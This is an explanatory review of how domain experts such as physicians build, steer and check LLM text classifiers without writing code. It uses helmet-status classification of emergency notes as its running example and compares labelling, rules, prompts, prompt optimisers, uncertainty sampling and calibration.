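# Human-in-the-loop AI for domain experts without technical training: tool design and the risk of over-reliance

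## What it means for an expert to steer a language-model classifier

In human-in-the-loop AI systems, a person shapes or checks the output. Some of these systems serve domain experts, such as physicians, who know the subject of a body of text well but have little or no training in programming or machine learning. These experts often want a classifier, a program that, like a spam filter, assigns each item in a collection to one of a fixed set of categories.

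For example, when an injured cyclist arrives at an emergency department, a nurse or doctor types a short note about what happened, and that note is often the hospital's only record of whether the patient wore a helmet. King County, Washington, repealed its helmet law for adult cyclists in March 2022, and Zhou, deGrauw and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Natural Language Processing Algorithm to Identify Helmet Use*, wanted to track helmet use in the years around the repeal. Reading all the notes by hand would have taken too long. A classifier would label each note "helmet", "no helmet" or "cannot determine".

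It is trivial to classify helmet use from a note that reads "was wearing a helmet", but staff write in a hurry. *Use of Generative AI to Identify Helmet Status Among Patients* (Burford, Itzkowitz and colleagues, 2024) includes phrases from US emergency notes such as "w/o helmet", "?helmet", "helmet ns" (presumably "not stated") and "cracked helmet", which implies that the patient was wearing one.

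### What a classifier used to cost

A text rule is the simplest kind of classifier. *Injuries With Electric vs Conventional Scooters and Bicycles* counted a patient as helmeted if the narrative contained "helm", unless "no", "without" or a similar word came before it. In a manual check, the rule was right for 300 of 316 narratives. As written, it also counts patients as helmeted when the narrative contains "?helmet" or "helmet ns".

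The alternative was to train a classifier on examples. Zhou and colleagues labelled 335 notes by hand, wrote Python code that turned each note into a list of weighted word counts, and fitted a series of decision trees to predict the label from those counts. They used only two labels, one for a helmet and one that combined "no helmet" with "not mentioned". Their classifier can therefore measure how often notes record helmet use, but not what share of riders wore no helmet.

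Bigger projects needed far more labelling. In *Deep Learning Transformer Models for Building a Comprehensive and Real-time Trauma Observatory* (Chenais, Gil-Jardiné and colleagues, 2023), 16 coders, including emergency physicians and nurses, spent five months labelling 69,110 notes from a Bordeaux hospital so that a model could learn to sort injuries by cause. In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026), models trained to extract nine signs and symptoms from Dutch general-practice notes needed at least 800 labelled notes to perform adequately. A specialist who wanted such a classifier also needed a programmer.

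### How a prompt replaces the training

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a given text continues. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. To get a classifier, the user writes a prompt whose natural continuation is the name of a category. For the helmet task it could read:

> Below is a note from an emergency department. Decide whether the patient was wearing a helmet at the time of the injury. Answer with exactly one of these labels: helmet, no helmet, cannot determine. If the note does not mention a helmet, or the writer was unsure, answer "cannot determine".

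Software then appends the first note to the prompt, sends both to the model, stores the returned label, and repeats this with the next note. A language model given such instructions is an LLM classifier. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) lists the same elements: the task, the possible classes and the form of the answer. A prompt that also includes a few notes with their correct labels is called few-shot, and one without examples is called zero-shot. The instructions, categories, output fields and examples together form the specification. Steering the classifier means changing what it does without writing code, by editing the specification or by supplying labels, rules or corrections.

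The model can start without labelled notes because it has already learned from its training text that "unhelmeted" and "w/o helmet" mean the same thing. A classifier built on word counts has to learn each phrase from examples. In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) prompted a model small enough to run on a laptop to find 16 signs and symptoms in 236 Dutch emergency reports, choosing each answer from a fixed list. Its accuracy was 0.910 with a minimal prompt and 0.929 with added context, such as explanations of abbreviations and rules about negation. Two emergency physicians doing the same task scored 0.961 and 0.951.

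Labels are still useful. Schipper and colleagues used 100 labelled reports to develop their prompts and the other 236 to test them. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a zero-shot LLM found 93 to 96 per cent of the self-harm cases among the notes that reached it, but it raised so many false alarms that the researchers used labelled data to train a further classifier on top. How well prompting works also depends on the model. Spiero and colleagues also tried prompting their two Dutch models, older designs that needed converting before they could generate text, and for most symptoms these gave every note the same answer.

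The wording of a prompt can change a model's classifications drastically. In late 2023 Burford and colleagues ran three prompts over the same 54,569 notes in ChatGPT-4. The first took five minutes to write and only named the three categories. Of the notes to which it gave a definite status, the model classified 84 per cent as helmeted. The second prompt contained every search phrase the researchers had compiled, about four hours' work, and the figure fell to 46 per cent, in line with their own text search. A third prompt, with a few sample phrases for each category, produced 12 per cent. Models have improved a great deal since, and a current one should seldom misread "w/o helmet". Still, *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns clinicians that minor changes of wording can alter the output markedly.

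### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well a classifier works, someone has to compare its labels with reference labels, the answers that count as correct. Suppose a physician labels 200 notes and the classifier then labels the same 200. The counts below are invented, but the large share of notes with no usable information is realistic. That share was about four in five in the data that Burford and colleagues used.

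| Physician's label | Classifier: helmet | Classifier: no helmet | Classifier: cannot determine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | 18 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| No helmet | 6 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Cannot determine | 0 | 3 | 157 | 160 |
| Total | 24 | 15 | 161 | 200 |

The classifier's labels match the physician's on 187 of the 200 notes, an accuracy of 93.5 per cent, but its results for the "no helmet" category look much worse. It assigned that label 15 times and was right 12 times, so its precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) is 12/15, or 0.80. The physician found 20 patients without a helmet, and the classifier identified 12 of them, so its recall (the share of true cases found) is 12/20, or 0.60.

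F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.69

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. A useless classifier that labelled all 200 notes "no helmet" would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18. With several categories, researchers often report the plain average of the F1 scores, called macro F1. Here the three scores are 0.82, 0.69 and 0.98, which average 0.83.

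The errors lean one way, though none of these numbers shows this directly. The classifier labelled six patients without helmets as wearing them and made no mistakes in the opposite direction. Of the 39 notes to which it gave a definite status, it labelled 24 (62 per cent) "helmet", when the physician's labels put the true figure at half. A researcher using the classifier to estimate how many cyclists wear helmets would therefore overestimate the share, despite its 93.5 per cent accuracy.

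### The building loop and the reviewing loop

An expert can be in the loop at two stages. One is building the classifier, when the expert reads some notes, writes a specification, runs it, checks the labels and revises. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues, 2026) presents Libretto, a tool organised around this cycle and designed with seven cancer research teams. Sometimes the right outcome is to give up on a category. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes an LLM classifier that sorted the requests people typed into a health-record search tool. After physicians reviewed its output, the team excluded four of the classifier's fields as too unreliable to interpret.

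The reviewing loop begins once the classifier is in use. The expert sees a note with its label and accepts or corrects the label.

Experts can be misled while building a classifier because they check only a handful of notes out of thousands. A physician who opens the 15 notes labelled "no helmet" in the table above will find that 12 are right and may be satisfied. The eight patients the classifier missed are under the other two labels, where the physician has not looked. A good test result may also not hold when the prompt is run again. Burford and colleagues compared the output of their longest prompt on 7 December 2023 with human coding of 400 notes and found almost perfect agreement. They then repeated the prompt in four new sessions, and in three of them ChatGPT put about 2,900 patients without helmets into the helmet category. A programmer can reduce this variation by setting the model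 to pick its most probable output every time, as Karayanni, Awwad and colleagues did in StructEase, a tool physicians use to refine a helmet classifier (*Keeping Experts in the Loop*, 2024). Specialists using an ordinary chat window may not have this setting.

In the reviewing loop, the risk is that the expert relies on the label instead of reading the note closely. The label "Helmet" can look plausible to a tired reviewer even when the note says "helmet ns", and automation bias, the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for evidence, makes the reviewer more likely to accept it. That mistake affects only one record, whereas an error in the specification recurs in every note of the same kind.

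The loop of building a classifier, checking its output and correcting it is older than language models. In conventional machine learning, domain experts supplied data and comments while engineers did everything else. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes a team that grouped proteins by structure and then met with biochemists, who said that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The team adjusted the parameters and then had to arrange another meeting. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) had already proposed a much shorter cycle. In its program, Crayons, a user with no background in machine learning brushed over parts of an image to mark them as foreground or background. The program retrained at once and displayed its new guess, and the user brushed again wherever the guess was wrong. *Power to the People* argues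 that quick, small updates like these let people with little or no expertise in machine learning steer a system by low-effort trial and error. Crayons users steered by adding examples, whereas an expert using a language model can also state the rule in words.

### The argument for keeping an expert in the loop

The hope behind such tools is that an expert in the loop makes an LLM classifier safe to use. "Safe" here means that wrong labels seldom reach whatever depends on them, be it a helmet statistic or a self-harm alert, in a number or of a kind that does harm. The argument has five premises:

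1. The tool gives the expert effective control. If a physician adds an instruction about "helmet ns", the classifier handles those notes differently afterwards and does not get worse elsewhere.
2. The expert can put their judgement into a form that the model follows.
3. The expert can tell when the classifier is accurate enough for the purpose.
4. The expert notices wrong output when the classifier is in use.
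5. The expert is free to overrule it, with the time and the authority to do so.

Strength in one premise can partly compensate for weakness in another. For instance, a very attentive reviewer makes up for a crude specification. But nobody will review 54,569 notes one at a time, so research on that scale depends almost entirely on the third premise. A classifier may still be safe when a premise fails, if it is accurate enough to need no correction, but its safety then does not come from the expert.

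Supporters argue that specialists, unlike engineers, know what the categories mean. One note in the data of Burford and colleagues contained "-loc or helmet use". An emergency physician would see that the minus sign applies to both loss of consciousness and helmet use, but the model and the text search both got it wrong. Someone also has to decide what counts as wearing a helmet. The researchers' list counted "helmet fell" as wearing one and "removed helmet" as not wearing one. Programming skill is not enough to judge whether that is sensible, because the answer depends on what a helmet does in a crash and what the study is for.

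*Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) offers some experimental support for this. It compared prompts for finding psychological constructs, such as negative core beliefs, in text. Definitions, inclusion and exclusion criteria, and examples, all of which a specialist could write, improved the model's agreement with expert coders more than technical devices such as giving the model a persona or having it reason step by step. However, the study measured success by agreement with experts, which somewhat favors expert wording, and the best prompts for two of the constructs did include a technical device.

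Supporters also point to the drawbacks of working through go-betweens. Karayanni and colleagues describe the usual collaboration between prompt engineers and domain experts as slow and hard to scale, and object that fully automatic methods of improving prompts waste the expert's knowledge. In Sivaraman and colleagues' projects, clinicians and technical staff spent hours working out which notes to include. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026), which comes from product research rather than medicine, reports that anyone who can briefly describe a category in English can now change the classifier, so researchers who know the subject but little about machine learning can help set it up and maintain it.

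These points mainly support the second premise, but they do not settle it. The clinicians who worked with Sivaraman and colleagues knew where to look in the notes and still ran into obstacles in twelve of fourteen tasks. The points are much less relevant to the later premises, because a physician may know exactly what "no helmet" means without knowing how to estimate recall from a sample of 200 notes or how to stay alert while checking the two-thousandth note.

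## Ways to steer a classifier without code

A physician who notices that a helmet classifier labels notes reading "helmet ns" as "helmet" can correct this in four ways without a programmer. The physician can label a batch of such notes "cannot determine" and have software learn from them, write a rule that matches the phrase, add a sentence to the prompt, or correct the wrong labels and let software reword the prompt. The methods differ in how far they give the physician the effective control that the argument's first premise requires, and in how much the physician can see afterwards.

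### Labels, rules and instructions

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison of the first three methods. The researchers built one tool for each method and asked 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to filter YouTube comments on gun control.

In the labelling tool, the user marked comments "remove" or "keep". The software turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, trained a simple statistical model on the marked comments, and then showed the user the ones the model was least certain about. The user could review the labels but could not trace a wrong decision to any of them, so the only way to correct it was to label more comments. One participant worried that if all the unwanted comments happened to mention Texas, the software would pick out anything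 about Texas.

The rule tool worked with lists of phrases. A user could tell it to remove any comment that contained an insult from one list and a political party from another, unless it also contained a phrase from a list of exceptions. The software suggested similar phrases, caught spelling variants, and highlighted the words that had triggered each removal. Users can easily see why such a rule makes a mistake, but it is often hard to fix the rule. One participant who wanted to remove personal attacks against organisations listed attacks and organisations separately, but found that requiring a phrase from each list did not capture the relation between them.

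In the third tool, the user described a kind of unwanted comment in plain language and could add examples of what to remove and what to keep. A late 2023 version of GPT-4 applied each description separately, so the user could see which one had removed a comment, but not why. Users can read the description but can't reliably predict from it what the model will do. One participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt, and the model still didn't remove it.

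Each participant labelled 100 comments as a reference set and then spent 15 minutes with each tool, in random order. Prompts caught far more of the unwanted comments, with recall 0.23 higher than rules and 0.21 higher than labels. Their F1 was also higher, by 0.11 and 0.14 respectively. Rules were more precise than labels by 0.10, while the precision of prompts did not differ significantly from either. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three. Because prompts caught more unwanted comments without being more accurate overall, they must also have removed more comments that participants wanted to keep. Someone trying to escape harassment may gladly accept that, but in a helmet study the same tendency would inflate the count for any category the prompt described too broadly.

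Prompting was also the fastest method. Participants reached 95 per cent of their best F1 within five minutes on average, after reading only 53 comments, against 133 with labels and 127 with rules. Recall levelled off in the last five minutes, and precision hardly changed after the first two minutes. Participants mostly added descriptions of new kinds of unwanted comment, because refining an existing description took more thought. When they tried to refine one, they often imitated the other two methods by writing word lists into the prompt or pasting in misclassified comments as examples.

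Despite these differences, participants showed no significant overall preference. They found labelling less demanding and frustrating than rules or prompts, and it suited those who could recognise an unwanted comment but not define it. Rules suited narrow topics, such as news of a particular bombing, and prompts suited people with a general idea that they could put into words.

The participants were students filtering comments to their own taste, not clinicians applying a shared definition, and a current model would probably follow a description much better than GPT-4 did in 2023. Refining a description may well remain slower than drafting one, partly because it depends on how much effort people are willing to put into the wording.

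### Correcting outputs while software rewrites the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation hands the rewording to a language model. ProTeGi, one of the best-known versions, starts with a prompt and some labelled texts and repeats four steps:

1. Run the prompt on the texts and collect the mistakes.
2. Show a few of the mistakes to a language model and have it describe what is wrong with the prompt.
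3. Have the model rewrite the prompt in several ways to meet that criticism.
4. Score each new prompt against the labels and keep the best.

For the helmet task, the criticism might be that the prompt does not explain "ns", and the rewritten prompt would contain a sentence about it. The language model stays the same and only the text of the prompt changes, so an expert can read the result.

In a fully automatic run, the expert contributes only labels. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) argue in *Promptimizer* that this gives users no way to say which mistakes matter most, and that unrestricted rewriting tends to produce long, opaque prompts. Their method, also called Promptimizer, gives the prompt a fixed form: a general description, a list of what to catch, a list of what not to catch, and four examples. A language model drafts a reason for each mistake, and the software groups similar reasons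 into "failure patterns". For each group, the model proposes an edit, which may only add or change an item in one of the two lists.

The user can choose a failure pattern to fix, or pick a single mistake and edit the model's draft explanation of it. Editing the explanation guards against a prompt that fits only that comment. The software tests the proposed prompt edits on the user's labels, and the user decides which to adopt. The user can also edit the general description directly.

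Wang and colleagues tested this on 16 social media users, most of them graduate students. Each participant labelled 200 comments: 20 to create the filter, 80 to review it, and 100 for the final test. They then steered the filter through three rounds of changes, while ProTeGi ran for as many rounds from the same starting point without their steering. All 16 preferred to steer, although they found it fairly demanding. They rated the steered changes as easier to understand and more effective.

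In the final test, recall was 0.60 with both methods, and precision was 0.72 with steering and 0.73 without, which does not support the second rating. The automatic run did equally well with no further effort from the user. Steering gave participants a more readable prompt and a say in which errors to fix first. It may have shown no measurable benefit partly because participants were only imagining that they managed a channel, and several simply fixed the first mistake they saw.

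Ten YouTube creators, with audiences from under 500 to over a million subscribers, then used the method on their own channels for three weeks. The tool, Puffin, fetched new comments every hour and sorted them with each creator's filters. The creators made 41 filters, for things like scams, video ideas and questions about life in a wheelchair. They wanted fine control over filters that deleted comments from public view, but accepted less over filters that only collected comments for them to read. The filters did badly when they needed information that wasn't in the comment, for instance to remove comments unrelated to the video. An emergency physician would have the same problem if only the ambulance report mentioned a helmet. Running the language model cost $20 to $30 per creator per week. The trial had no comparison group, and the evidence that the filters worked well comes from the creators'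 own ratings.

In a simpler design, the user steers the classifier by choosing between prompts. In iPrOp, which Li and Klinger (2024) built for specialists without technical training, the user uploads labelled texts and describes the task. The software paraphrases the description and shows two prompts side by side, each with its F1 score, some sample labels and the model's explanations for them. The user picks one, and the software paraphrases again. Li and Klinger tested this only in simulation, with a program that always picked the prompt with the higher F1. Scores on three sets of emotion-labelled texts tended to rise over 15 rounds, but the simulation did not test whether a person who also weighs readability and explanations would choose well.

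### Tools tested with professionals

Social media users can decide for themselves what counts as unwanted, but professionals usually have to apply a definition they share with others. A few newer studies have involved professionals, including those of StructEase and Libretto (Sivaraman and colleagues).

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, took up the problem of the pasted comment that the model ignored. Their tool, Attune, makes the user's corrections binding. It places records on a scale, such as injury severity from 1 to 4, and begins by having a language model compare pairs of records and give reasons for each verdict. From these reasons it compiles criteria such as "unresponsive". A separate program, which is ordinary mathematics and not a language model, then assigns the scores. If the model judged patient A to be worse off than patient B, the program tries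 to satisfy

s(A) − s(B) ≥ 1

where s is the score. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so the program may break such conditions at a cost. It looks for the scores with the lowest total cost. The user's corrections are different, because the program may not break them. Once a clinician drags a patient to score 3, that patient stays there, and the other scores have to fit around it. A rule such as "unresponsive patients score 4" is just as binding. However, a language model still decides which patients count as unresponsive, and the rule will faithfully pass on any mistake it makes.

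Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a newer automatic prompt optimiser, on 86 simulated patients from a mass-casualty exercise. Both received the same information at each stage. The figures measure how often their scores matched the clinicians'.

| Information supplied | GEPA | Attune |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 36% | 60% |
| One example for each score | 46% | 63% |
| Written triage rules | 78% | 86% |

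Attune led from the start, so much of its lead must come from comparing patients with one another and not from the steering. The written rules made a far bigger difference than the examples did in either system. No clinicians operated the systems in this comparison, and the researchers translated the triage rules into Attune's criteria.

In a separate study, eight professionals, among them an emergency surgeon, used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. They rated their sense of control at 4 out of 5 on average. The surgeon added age as a criterion because blood loss is more serious in a child. The surgeon also wanted more deeply nested rules than Attune offered, since altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in trauma. The study did not compare Attune with another tool, and it measured opinions and behaviour, not accuracy. The rules shown to users describe patterns that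 the software found in the scores, and Chopra and colleagues warn against reading them as the causes of the model's judgements.

Experts can give a correction in several forms, and some of these work better than others. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied a project in which two experts sorted the things tutors say to students into categories of teaching strategy. The experts had spent six months refining their codebook, which is in effect a specification. The researchers went back to its earliest version, picked out cases on which several language models disagreed, and tried three ways of getting help from experts:

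- The experts edited revisions that a model had drafted.
- They answered a model's questions about unclear rules, without seeing the transcripts.
- They labelled the disputed cases and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the codebook accordingly.

Labelling with reasons worked best. Language models using the resulting codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the best version of question-answering and 57.8 per cent for the codebook that had taken six months. The experts put in only a few extra hours. These results suggest that specialists may contribute more by judging real cases and explaining why than by refining the instructions themselves. But this was a single project, and even with the best codebook, more than a third of the models' labels differed from the experts'.

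Other tools divide the work in the same way. In *CentaurTA Studio* (2026), which helps researchers sort qualitative material into themes, the expert edits draft feedback, and an optimiser condenses the approved points into principles that the expert can read and change. The tool in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) drafts the reason for a correction so the user can concentrate on the judgement. It then shows the outputs of the old and new prompts side by side.

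A change should also not make the classifier worse elsewhere. For example, a sentence about "helmet ns" might lead the model to label "helmet, no LOC" as unclear too. Puffin estimates how many mistakes each proposed edit would fix and how many it would introduce, but only among comments the user has already labelled. Attune highlights every record whose score has changed, labelled or not, and someone then has to read them.

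### The case for full automation

If steering does not raise accuracy, an expert may have better uses for their time. The best results for automation come from *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026). The paper uses GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, to improve a prompt that asks whether a clinical text contains a medical error, such as a wrong diagnosis that annotators inserted. GEPA's second model, the reflector, receives each mistake with the erroneous sentence and its correction, which helps it identify the medical knowledge the prompt lacks. GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation text, even if its average is mediocre, so a useful instruction about a rare case can carry over into a later prompt.

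GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.9 to 78.5 per cent. Two doctors scored 79.6 and 71.6 per cent on the same task. GPT-5's accuracy also rose, from 57.6 to 72.9 per cent, on notes from a hospital system that had supplied no training texts. The reflector is no longer needed once the prompt is finished, so a hospital can use a powerful model to write the prompt and a smaller one to apply it on the hospital's own computers. Using a commercial service as the reflector still means sending it the training notes, but Myles and colleagues also had some success with reflectors that run locally.

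Automation has other advantages. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) criticises revising prompts by hand because it leaves a poor audit trail and is hard to reproduce. An optimiser can also treat some errors as more serious than others. A team looking for self-harm cases could penalise a missed case more heavily than a false alarm, which is difficult to do by rewording the prompt.

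The drawback is that this approach needs labels. Myles and colleagues had 2,189 labelled texts for the reflector to learn from and another 574 for choosing between prompts. With fewer labels, the benefit shrinks or disappears. In *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026), a project on an archive of interviews with displaced Karelians, researchers first refined their prompt by hand, then had two language models revise it using the errors on 20 labelled items at a time. Only 7 of the 20 new prompts did better on the remaining items, and the gains were small. In the tutoring project of He and colleagues, two automatic optimisers had no reference labels, and both produced codebooks that did worse than the experts' first draft.

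*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested prompts that language models wrote themselves for extracting data from research articles. The models first searched the internet for advice on prompting and for the terminology of the field. Every model was less accurate with its own prompt than with the one an expert had designed. Automation can take over the wording of prompts, but the extraction still depends on someone who knows the right answers.

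The finished prompt may also be hard to check. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), GEPA expanded a prompt from about 12 lines to about 80. The task was to judge whether a support conversation had collected the right details for reissuing a card. The longer prompt was more accurate, and different language models agreed with one another much more often when they used it. It was also more explicit. For example, the original had "street, city, zip, etc.", while the new one defined which parts of an address were essential. An expert can read 80 lines, but it is much harder to predict the effect of changing one.

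### The case for working with engineers

Even a tool that requires no code needs someone to install it, connect it to the hospital's records and keep patient data secure. Engineers also know about settings that a specialist may never think to ask for. It is unclear whether specialists and engineers can work together without the slow exchanges that these tools were supposed to end.

LLARS, which Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues (2026) developed for research on online counselling, lets counsellors and developers write a prompt together in the same editor. The prompt is divided into blocks, and everyone sees each other's typing live. Every block has its own version history, so a counsellor can undo a change to the definition of a category without losing the developer's work on the output format. The software then runs any combination of prompts and models on a set of texts. For example, 50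 email threads, two prompts and two models produce 200 outputs. Counsellors judge these without knowing which prompt or model produced them, which keeps them from favouring their own wording.

Steigerwald and colleagues interviewed six domain experts and three developers. Both groups said the shared workspace had finally let them work together, and the experts reported that they could write prompts and evaluate outputs without outside help. The interviews did not cover whether the prompts were better than those the experts would have written alone, and the people who built LLARS also ran the evaluation.

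*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system with a stricter division of labour. Policy specialists review the policy description that the model receives and label a set of test cases. The prompt is then optimised, and the team may not use it until the labels it produces are close enough to the specialists'. The specialists control the definition and the test without having to edit the prompt.

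AI agents that write code may eventually take over some of the engineers' work. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), six clinicians tried a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 turned their plain-language requests into working medical AI models. In a model for detecting a collapsed lung, clinical knowledge helped reduce reliance on a misleading shortcut, and the correlation measuring that reliance fell from 0.53 to 0.07. All six clinicians found communication with the agent efficient, but they also said that models built this way would need extensive external testing before clinical use.

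### The tradeoffs

The table compares the options. The first three rows are based mainly on the experiment with 37 students. The entries on technical staff are judgements from how the tools work, since none of the studies measured this.

| Method | Expert effort | Starting accuracy | Ease of later change | Legibility of the result | Dependence on technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling examples | Many small, easy decisions | Low at first, improves with more labels | Poor: no way to target one kind of error | Low: only the labels are visible | Low once the tool is running |
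| Writing rules | High: the expert must think of the phrases | Good precision, low recall | Easy to add a phrase, hard to allow for context | High: the tool shows which words triggered a decision | Low for word lists |
| Writing instructions | Low for a first draft, high for refinement | Best F1 of the first three within minutes | Easy to edit, hard to predict the effect | Medium: the text is readable, the model's use of it is not | Low for a trial, higher for thousands of notes |
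| Correcting outputs while software rewrites the prompt | Medium: labels, reasons and a choice of edits | About the same as full automation in the one direct test | Good: the expert can target an error and preview the effect | High if the tool keeps the prompt in a fixed form | Low in daily use, higher for set-up |
| Full automation | Labels only, but often a great many | High with thousands of labels, unreliable with few | Requires new labels and another run | Medium: readable, but often long | High for set-up |
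| Joint work with engineers | Shared editing and evaluation | Not measured | Good while the engineers are available | High with a version history | High throughout |

A physician who needs a helmet classifier this week would probably do best to start with written instructions, which can produce a usable first version in minutes. Software that learns from corrections becomes more useful later, when the remaining errors are harder to describe. The physician will have to label some notes anyway to measure the classifier's accuracy. An optimiser can also learn from labelled notes, but not from those set aside for the test, because a prompt tuned to those notes will seem more accurate than it is.

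## Choosing which cases the expert reviews

Labels and corrections improve a classifier only on the kinds of notes the expert reviews. A collection may contain tens of thousands of notes, and an expert has time for a few dozen, so the tool has to choose which ones to show. If it chooses badly, a physician can spend a whole session confirming obvious labels, such as "helmet" for a note that says "was wearing a helmet".

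### StructEase and SamplEase

StructEase, the helmet tool from Karayanni and colleagues, addresses this problem directly. The physician uploads the notes, names the categories and describes the task, and a language model writes a first prompt. A sampling algorithm called SamplEase then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a random 10 per cent of the notes the physician has not yet labelled.
2. Classify them with the current prompt.
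3. Compute a confidence score for each note.
4. Within each category, pick the ten notes with the lowest scores.
5. Ask the physician to label these notes.
6. Pass the notes on which the physician and the classifier disagreed to a language model, which rewrites the instructions and adds examples.

The physician can stop after any round and run the latest prompt on the whole collection. With three categories, the physician labels 30 notes per round. Karayanni and colleagues had 17,888 notes, so the first round would classify about 1,790 of them, and the physician would see fewer than 2 per cent of that batch.

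Most emergency notes don't mention a helmet, so without the quota in step 4, these notes could crowd out the rest. The quota is based on the classifier's labels because nobody knows the true categories yet.

The confidence score comes from the way a language model produces text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a probability. The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

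confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = exp((1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.99, the product is 0.713 and its cube root is about 0.89. The product alone would make long answers look less certain than short ones, and taking the root corrects for length.

However, the formula suits a bare label better than the answers StructEase's prompts produce. The prompts have the model reason step by step, and the score averages over every token of the completion, so a low score can reflect unusual wording rather than a doubtful label. Suppose two completions each have 60 tokens, one of which is the label. In the first, the label has a probability of 0.5 and every other token 0.99, which gives a score of 0.979. In the second, the label has a probability of 0.99 and every other token 0.97, which gives a score of 0.970. The physician sees the second completion first,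 even though its label is less doubtful.

### The 2024 evaluation

Karayanni and colleagues tested StructEase in 2024 with GPT-4o mini, a small model for its time. Two physicians independently labelled 2,000 of the notes and settled disagreements by discussion. Over six runs, the average macro F1 was 0.935 with the first prompt, 0.973 after one round of labelling and 0.986 after two. The "no helmet" category improved most, from 0.88 to 0.98.

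The researchers also compared SamplEase with random sampling over a single round, again with six runs each. The median F1 was 0.974 with SamplEase and 0.959 with random notes, a difference that just reached statistical significance. It is unclear how much of this difference came from the confidence score, because the random sample apparently had no quota for each category. If about four in five notes had no usable information, as in the similar data that Burford and colleagues used, 30 random notes would include only about six with a definite helmet status. SamplEase would show the physician 20 notes that the classifier had labelled "helmet" or "no helmet". Random sampling with the same quota might have done nearly as well.

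The comparison with other methods was closer still:

| Method | Expert labels used | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a person | None | 0.735 | 0.730 |
| StructEase, first prompt | None | 0.935 | Not reported |
| DSPy with step-by-step reasoning | None | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| StructEase, one round | 30, targeted | 0.973 | 0.988 |
| DSPy, optimised | 30, random | 0.980 | 0.991 |
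| StructEase, two rounds | 60, targeted | 0.986 | 0.995 |

DSPy is a programming framework that generates prompts automatically. A prompt written by a language model was already far better than the human-written one, so most of the gain came before the physicians' labels were used. With 30 random labels, the optimised version of DSPy beat StructEase with 30 targeted ones. Its score also lies within the 95 per cent confidence interval of StructEase's best result (0.972 to 0.997). However, Karayanni and colleagues describe this version of DSPy as also retraining the model on the labels, so the two methods are not quite comparable. The two best methods differ in accuracy by about eight errors on 2,000 notes.

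Helmet status is easy to classify because the answer usually lies in two or three words, so no method had much room to improve on the others. A current model would probably start from a higher score. The evaluation covered only this task and measured only the classifier. Karayanni and colleagues left how experts judge its output to future research.

### Errors made with high confidence

SamplEase is a form of uncertainty sampling, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) traces to a 1994 proposal by Lewis and Gale. Uncertainty sampling is based on the idea that a classifier learns more from labels on hard cases than on easy ones. According to *LLM on a Budget* (2025), it is the most widely used strategy of its kind because it is simple and efficient.

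Different measures of uncertainty can pick different notes. Suppose the probabilities for "helmet", "no helmet" and "cannot determine" are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for note A, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for note B. Least-confidence sampling uses only the top probability, so it ranks the notes equally. Margin sampling uses the gap between the top two probabilities and picks A, where the gap is smaller (0.05 against 0.25). Entropy uses all three probabilities and picks B, where they are more spread out (1.50 bits against 1.23).

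All three measures miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. For example, a model might label every "helmet ns" note "helmet" with a probability of 0.99. As long as each round contains ten less certain "helmet" notes, the physician never sees a "helmet ns" note, however many rounds there are, and the prompt never changes. Similarly, if the prompt wrongly counts "helmet fell" as not wearing a helmet, the model may apply that definition with complete confidence.

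How often this happens depends on the confidence score's calibration and ranking. A model is well calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) notes that modern language models tend to be overconfident, so substantially fewer than 90 per cent of predictions with confidence above 0.9 may be right. Ranking is good if wrong answers score lower than right ones. Calibration matters if a tool shows the score to a reviewer or accepts every label above a threshold. A tool needs only a good ranking to choose the ten least certain notes.

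Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured both properties in five open models. One task, sorting news articles into four topics, closely resembles what an LLM classifier does. For ranking they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The models' AUROC on the news task ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, so their confidence was informative but far from reliable.

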